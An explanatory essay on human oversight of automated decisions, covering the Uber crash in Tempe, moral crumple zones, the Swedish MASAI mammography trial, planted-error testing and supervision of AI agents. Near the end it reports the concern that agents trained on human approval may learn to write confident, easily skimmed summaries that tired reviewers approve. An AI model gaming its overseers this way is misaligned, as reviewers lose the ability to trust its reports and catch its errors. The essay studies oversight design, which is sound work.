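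Elaine Herzberg's death in March 2018 was a failure of monitoring. An Uber test car was driving itself at night in Tempe, Arizona, when it hit her as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking down at a phone streaming a television programme. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, published its findings in 2019.

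The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded its record of her movement each time the classification changed. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross the road where there is no crossing. The software was programmed to wait one second after recognising an emergency before acting, to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber had also disabled the car maker's own emergency braking while the software was driving.

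Vasquez had the authority to brake and, in the NTSB's view, would probably have had time to avoid the crash if attentive. Vasquez therefore failed by not paying attention, rather than by misjudging what the car was doing. But Uber had designed the job in a way that made inattention likely. It had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one and seldom checked the recordings that would have shown operators using their phones. The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor.

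### Where the blame lands

Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable for Herzberg's death. They charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest person takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails, which protects the system and the company behind it.

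Elish developed the idea from older accidents, including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Public accounts of both focused on the operators' mistakes, although confusing displays and automation had helped cause those mistakes. Operators can still be at fault. Vasquez, for example, chose to look at the phone and could have stopped the car. The idea fits better where the person had no realistic way to prevent the harm, as when an employer allows a reviewer a second or two for each decision.

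Kentucky, where the recommendation took blame away from the judge, seems to show the opposite. The difference lies in what the person did. Someone who follows a recommendation can cite it in their defence, while someone who wrongly overrides it takes the blame alone. This fits the Polish clerks' fear of their supervisors, since a clerk who thought a score was probably wrong might still have found it safer to accept it. Operators such as Vasquez lack even that protection, because their whole job is to intervene when the machine fails, so doing nothing counts as the mistake.

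### What reviewers report

Interviews and surveys can reveal such pressures, but a database of decisions cannot. In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) uses several methods to study the Polish profiling system and argues that earlier research paid too much attention to the limits of people's thinking. She finds that policy, the organisation, professional standards and the technology itself all shape how front-line staff oversee software. This would explain why practice varied so much between Polish job centres. In many, staff effectively left the decision to the computer, while in others they treated its answer as one part of a broader assessment.

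Ben Green, who surveyed oversight policies and found little evidence to support them, gave a similar account to the *Financial Times* in 2025. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him as saying that overseers are often "on a tight schedule". He also doubted, much as Bainbridge did, that people who predict poorly can evaluate a machine's predictions well.

Reviewers may also follow software they do not trust. In a government evaluation, 44% of Polish job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed, although staff had accepted about 99% of its results. The acceptance rate was therefore a poor measure of trust. Poland decided to abolish the system after its Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have determined what data the system used.

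Reviewers' accounts have their own weaknesses. Staff may blame their workload for a mistake that came from inattention, and they cannot report errors they never noticed. Their answers are more convincing when other evidence agrees, as it did for the bail judges, whose decisions broadly matched the factors they said they considered.

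## Trials and proposals for dividing the work differently

The Polish clerks could change a score, but they had little time to do so and good reason to fear the consequences. Because people also miss rare errors and follow plausible advice, an agency might arrange the work so that less depends on one person noticing a mistake. Researchers have tested a few such arrangements, mostly in medicine. Lawyers, regulators and computer scientists have proposed others, with much less evidence to support them.

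### The Swedish mammography trial

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, although only about one in 200 leads to a cancer diagnosis. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether software could decide which mammograms need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to either the usual two readings without AI or screening with AI (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

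In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists saw the score from the start, but were supposed to examine the images before switching on the software's marks for suspicious areas. They were also told to recall women in roughly the riskiest 1% for further tests, except for obvious false alarms.

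| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. The bottom row, from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, counts interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. These matter because a radiologist working alone might trust a low AI score and miss a cancer, which could later be diagnosed as an interval cancer.

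The trial found no sign that this happened often enough to outweigh the benefits of AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers aimed to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the upper limit of the interval is just within that margin. *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* (Allegretto) reports a 12% reduction, but the results are also compatible with no reduction.

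It is harder to tell whether patients benefited from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. Interval cancers fell by only 11, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed within two years without the additional detection. Finding them early may still save lives, since many were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. But some might never have caused harm, and *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

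MASAI's designers wanted the score to make radiologists more suspicious of high-risk mammograms and less suspicious of low-risk ones, which Hernström and colleagues call a "beneficial bias". Signal detection theory supports this bias, because the best threshold for reporting a cancer is lower where cancer is more common. However, the radiologists did not simply follow the software, and recalled only 39% of the women it placed in the highest-risk category, despite their instructions.

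The trial had no group in which AI worked alone, so it cannot show whether the radiologists improved on the software. It also cannot separate the effect of the scores from the effect of the marks. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial supports removing the second reader in most cases, but not removing both.

Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), notes that the trial took place in one country, with one AI system and fairly experienced readers. Results from elsewhere are encouraging. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a study of 463,094 women in Germany found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, and Denmark's programme found more cancers with fewer false alarms after introducing AI. Neither assigned women at random, so other differences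 could explain part of the gain. England began a large trial at 30 sites in November 2026, according to The Citizen's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

In another design, radiologists see the software's result only after giving their own judgment. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which any mammogram above a set risk score went to a consensus meeting even if the radiologists had passed it. This keeps the first judgments independent, but may lose some of the help AI can provide during reading. Hernström and colleagues report that in studies in Sweden and Hungary, one radiologist plus AI found only 4% to 5% more cancers than two radiologists without it. They suggest that MASAI's larger gain could come from its different software or from showing radiologists the AI's results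 as they read.

### Sending people only some of the cases

An agency could go further than MASAI and let software decide most cases, referring only the doubtful ones to a person. The earlier model shows why this might work. The software was wrong on 20 of 1,000 claims, and an officer who reviewed them all, catching 60% of errors and overriding 5% of right answers, raised the number of errors to 57. Suppose the software instead refers only the 50 claims it is least sure of, and these include 12 of its 20 errors. The same officer corrects about seven of the 12 and overrides about two of the 38 correct ones. That leaves 15 errors, and the officer reads 50 files instead of 1,000.

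Referral helps, even though the officer is no better at the job, because 24% of the referred recommendations are wrong, well above the break-even rate of 7.7%. The benefit disappears if the software cannot identify its doubtful answers. Fifty claims chosen at random would contain only one error on average, and reviewing them would leave about 22 errors in total. The calculation also assumes that the officer does as well on the referred claims as on the rest, though the referred claims may be harder.

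Some medical software already works without a person checking each result. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which software examined 900 people with diabetes for eye disease. It detected 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. This is good evidence that software can do the first screening, but it missed about one in eight people with the disease, and no specialist reread the images to catch those cases.

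Referral can also give people better evidence instead of a second look at the same evidence. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustMRI, a randomised trial at Karolinska University Hospital that used AI to select women for an additional MRI scan. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports the latest results for women whose mammograms looked normal but whom AI considered high-risk. The rate of what the trial calls "early detection failure" was more than five times lower among those who had the scan than among those who did not. This shows that the scan helped the women AI had selected, but not that AI selects women better than another method would. In a benefits office, the equivalent would be to ask the claimant's bank for a letter before an officer sees the file.

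Referral fails when the software assigns high confidence to a wrong answer. The EDPS warns that a system may not detect that a case is unusual, and that even one that detects its own uncertainty will not hand over the case unless its designers have built a way to do so. The EDPS cites Babylon Health's symptom checker, used in a British general practice service, which sometimes missed signs of serious conditions such as heart attacks.

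An agency can look for confident errors by checking a random sample of unreviewed cases. In the example, eight errors remain among 950 unreferred claims, and a sample of 100 would miss all eight about 41% of the time. The EDPS adds that sampling usually finds errors after they have done harm, and does not directly help people whose cases are not sampled. It recommends checking more of the high-risk and low-confidence decisions, and using what reviewers find to correct the system.

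### Planting known errors

When real errors are this rare, an agency can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting errors. Airports use a version of this called threat image projection. While a screener X-rays bags, the system occasionally inserts an image of a fictional threat, then tells the screener whether they caught it. Evans and colleagues similarly slipped old mammograms into radiologists' normal work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends planting errors in the output of AI agents too, and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or more training.

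Suppose an agency plants 50 wrong recommendations among 5,000 cases, and its officers override 30 of them. The estimated catch rate is 30/50, or 60%. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the margin of error:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the observed catch rate (0.60), *n* is the number of planted errors (50), and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is roughly 46% to 72%. The agency can say that its officers catch many such errors and miss many others, but not whether they catch more than half.

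The agency can also use the estimate to help work out how many real errors it is missing. If officers catch 60% of all errors, and investigators confirm that they corrected 60 genuine errors in the other 4,950 cases, then the software made about 100 errors and the officers missed about 40. With a catch rate anywhere from 46% to 72%, they could have missed between about 23 and 70.

Planted errors measure an office's performance better than an individual officer's. Reducing the margin of error to about five percentage points either way would require about 370 planted errors, or 37,000 cases at the same rate of one per 100. An officer who reviews 500 cases would see about five planted errors, far too few to justify retraining or discipline.

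The estimate also depends on planted errors being as hard to find as real ones. Whoever plants them can include only the kinds of mistake they know about, so officers may do well on the test while missing a new fault in the software. Using errors that claimants have exposed on appeal would make the test more realistic. The agency should also include recommendations it knows to be right, because officers worried about missing planted errors may override more recommendations, whether right or wrong. It must also make sure that no planted recommendation leads to a real suspension.

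We can be less confident that planting errors keeps people alert. The EDPS credits threat image projection with preventing complacency, which is plausible because people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. But in the example, 50 planted errors would raise the share of wrong recommendations only from about 2% to 3%. Researchers also can't tell from screeners' scores on planted threats whether the screeners find more real ones. To test that, they would have to compare screeners who see planted images with screeners who don't, using realistic threats that neither group has practised on.

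Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers may use the results for performance reviews. They also warn of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less useful once people try to score well on it. For example, an officer whose review times are monitored can leave a file open without reading it.

### Making the agency prove its case

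Green proposes institutional oversight, which would require an agency to show that its reviewers can oversee the software before the agency uses it. In the first stage, the agency writes a report on whether the software is appropriate. Green would rule out some uses, including facial recognition by the police, however accurate the software is. For other uses, whether the software is appropriate depends on how trustworthy it is and how much discretion the decision needs.

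| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy software | Mostly or only people | Only people |
| More trustworthy software | Mostly or only software | Mostly or only people |

Software may contribute to decisions marked "mostly or only people" in the table only if rigorous research shows that it helps. Green accepts that too much human involvement could worsen decisions marked "mostly or only software", as the break-even calculation implies.

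If the agency wants people and software to work together, its report must include evidence that they can. Green suggests testing the arrangement first with members of the public, then with the staff who would use it, and monitoring it after launch. In the second stage of the proposal, the public or an elected body reviews the report and decides whether the agency may go ahead. One model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, under which city departments must publish a report on any new surveillance technology and get the council's approval before using it.

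The main strength of this proposal is that it puts the burden of proof on the agency. In experiments, some reviewers helped and others did harm, so nobody can safely assume that the reviewers in a particular office help. However, Green offers no trial of the process. The Cambridge ordinance shows that a council can hold such a vote, but it does not show that voting leads to better decisions about software.

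Errors in the tests would also need to be as rare as they are in practice. If the software is wrong on 2% of claims, a test with 50 errors would need 2,500 claims. A national benefits system could afford that, but a small town might not be able to.

### Choosing a job for the person

The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that an agency has to decide what reviewers are there to do before testing them. They distinguish roles such as correcting errors, taking over when the system fails, giving reasons for decisions, protecting dignity, accepting legal responsibility and slowing the process down. Each role requires different working conditions. An officer who corrects errors needs access to the bank's records, while one who hears claimants' objections needs time to listen and the power to make exceptions. Some roles also conflict.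 For example, an officer meant to slow down suspensions cannot also be responsible for clearing the backlog.

Crootof and colleagues warn that combining people and machines does not automatically combine their strengths. In a passage the EDPS quotes, they say it can "foster the worst of both worlds", with people slowing the software down and the software's inflexibility preventing people from using their judgment. Their argument helps define what a test should measure, but does not show which roles people perform well.

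The EDPS lists twelve mistaken assumptions about oversight. Experiments have tested some of them, such as the assumption that explanations improve review. Another is that a reviewer can make up for defective software. IBM's Watson for Oncology sometimes recommended unsafe or unsuitable cancer treatments, and according to the EDPS, its providers relied on doctors to notice. Many of the doctors didn't have time to challenge the system or didn't understand it well enough to do so.

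The EDPS recommends measures including enough time for each review, training that includes examples of the system's failures, outside audits and a second reviewer for critical decisions. The second reviewer can check the first one's decision or judge the case without seeing that decision. Separate judgments protect against one reviewer copying the other, but both may still copy the software if they see its recommendation first. The evidence for these measures is uneven. Research on industrial process control supports showing trainees the system's failures, for example, but the evidence for many of the organisational measures is mainly accounts of what went wrong without them.

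### The people around the reviewer

Several of those accounts are more about the reviewer's relationships with other people than about the software. The EDPS reports that managers at some Polish job centres discouraged or prohibited changes to the scores because they feared scrutiny from above. Australia's Robodebt scheme (2016–2019) used software to compare welfare recipients' declared income with tax records and produce debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without a proper review, partly because managers' targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

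On a relational view of oversight, a reviewer's independence depends on what managers punish, whether colleagues support a challenge and whether the people affected can make themselves heard. A better screen or a longer explanation would not have changed the Robodebt targets. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend that nobody review an output if they benefit from its approval, and that organisations reward careful review instead of speed. The EDPS wants affected people to have an easy way to report errors and to learn what changed as a result. Similar complaints can together reveal a fault that a reviewer could not see in any one case.

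Cases such as Robodebt make these ideas credible but cannot show how much each one would help. To find out, an agency with many offices could randomly choose which ones first adopt a rule protecting officers from punishment for reasonable overrides. It could then plant errors and check whether officers in those offices caught more of them than officers in the others.

### Supporting people who oversee AI agents

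Most of these designs assume that a reviewer has one recommendation to check, but an AI agent might search a claimant's records, write to an employer, calculate the benefit and draft a decision, asking for permission several times. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who supervise agents face more material than they can follow, grow tired of approving requests and gradually lose the skills they need to judge the work. They add that if developers treat approval as a sign of success and train agents on it, the agents may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people approve.

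The proposed remedies divide the work between developers and the organisations that use AI agents. Developers would limit what an agent can do without permission, have software check whatever needs no judgment, and group related actions so that a person can review them together. They would also prompt reviewers at important moments with questions such as what evidence would change their minds. Organisations would schedule breaks, rotate staff between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI.

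The paper is a position paper that does not test these remedies together, and some have more support than others. It suggests that people record their own view before seeing the agent's, but doing so brought no overall improvement in the heart-sound trial. Limiting an agent's permissions has a more obvious benefit, because an agent that cannot suspend a payment cannot do so by mistake, even when the officer is tired, but someone else must then make every suspension.

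Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent requires authority to act, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The first point is convincing, but the second is a prediction. Experienced supervisors may still learn which of an agent's actions deserve attention, especially if they find out how earlier actions turned out.

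### Delay, unusual cases and the wish for a human answer

Institutional checks take time, and delay can cause harm. If new software would prevent 40 wrongful suspensions a month, a nine-month approval process would allow 360 that the software would have prevented. A council also cannot hold a public review of every update to software that changes every few months. Green would reserve his process for high-stakes decisions, but somebody would still have to decide how large a change requires a new approval. During the wait, an agency can run the new software in the background and compare its recommendations with officers' decisions, without acting on the recommendations. The comparison would also show whether the software would in fact prevent 40 wrongful suspensions a month, which matters because delaying bad software prevents harm.

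Removing individual review also takes away a safeguard for unusual cases. A claimant caring for a dying parent may look ordinary in the data, so the software will not refer the claim, and a small random sample will probably miss it. MASAI did not test this risk because a radiologist still read every woman's mammogram. The eye-disease trial is a closer test, but the signs of that disease are visible in the image, whereas the claimant's hardship may not appear in any record. Letting claimants request a review before a suspension takes effect would help only those who respond to the notice.

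Some people would want a human to decide even if the software made fewer mistakes. Green cites Aziz Huq, who argues that a general right to a human decision may be unwise, and Reuben Binns, who argues that individual justice requires human judgment when a decision depends on ethics and context. Measuring accuracy cannot settle that disagreement. An agency could partly accommodate both views by letting software approve straightforward payments and having an officer hear the claimant before any suspension. The officer would need the power to change the outcome. Otherwise, the claimant would get a hearing but not a human decision.
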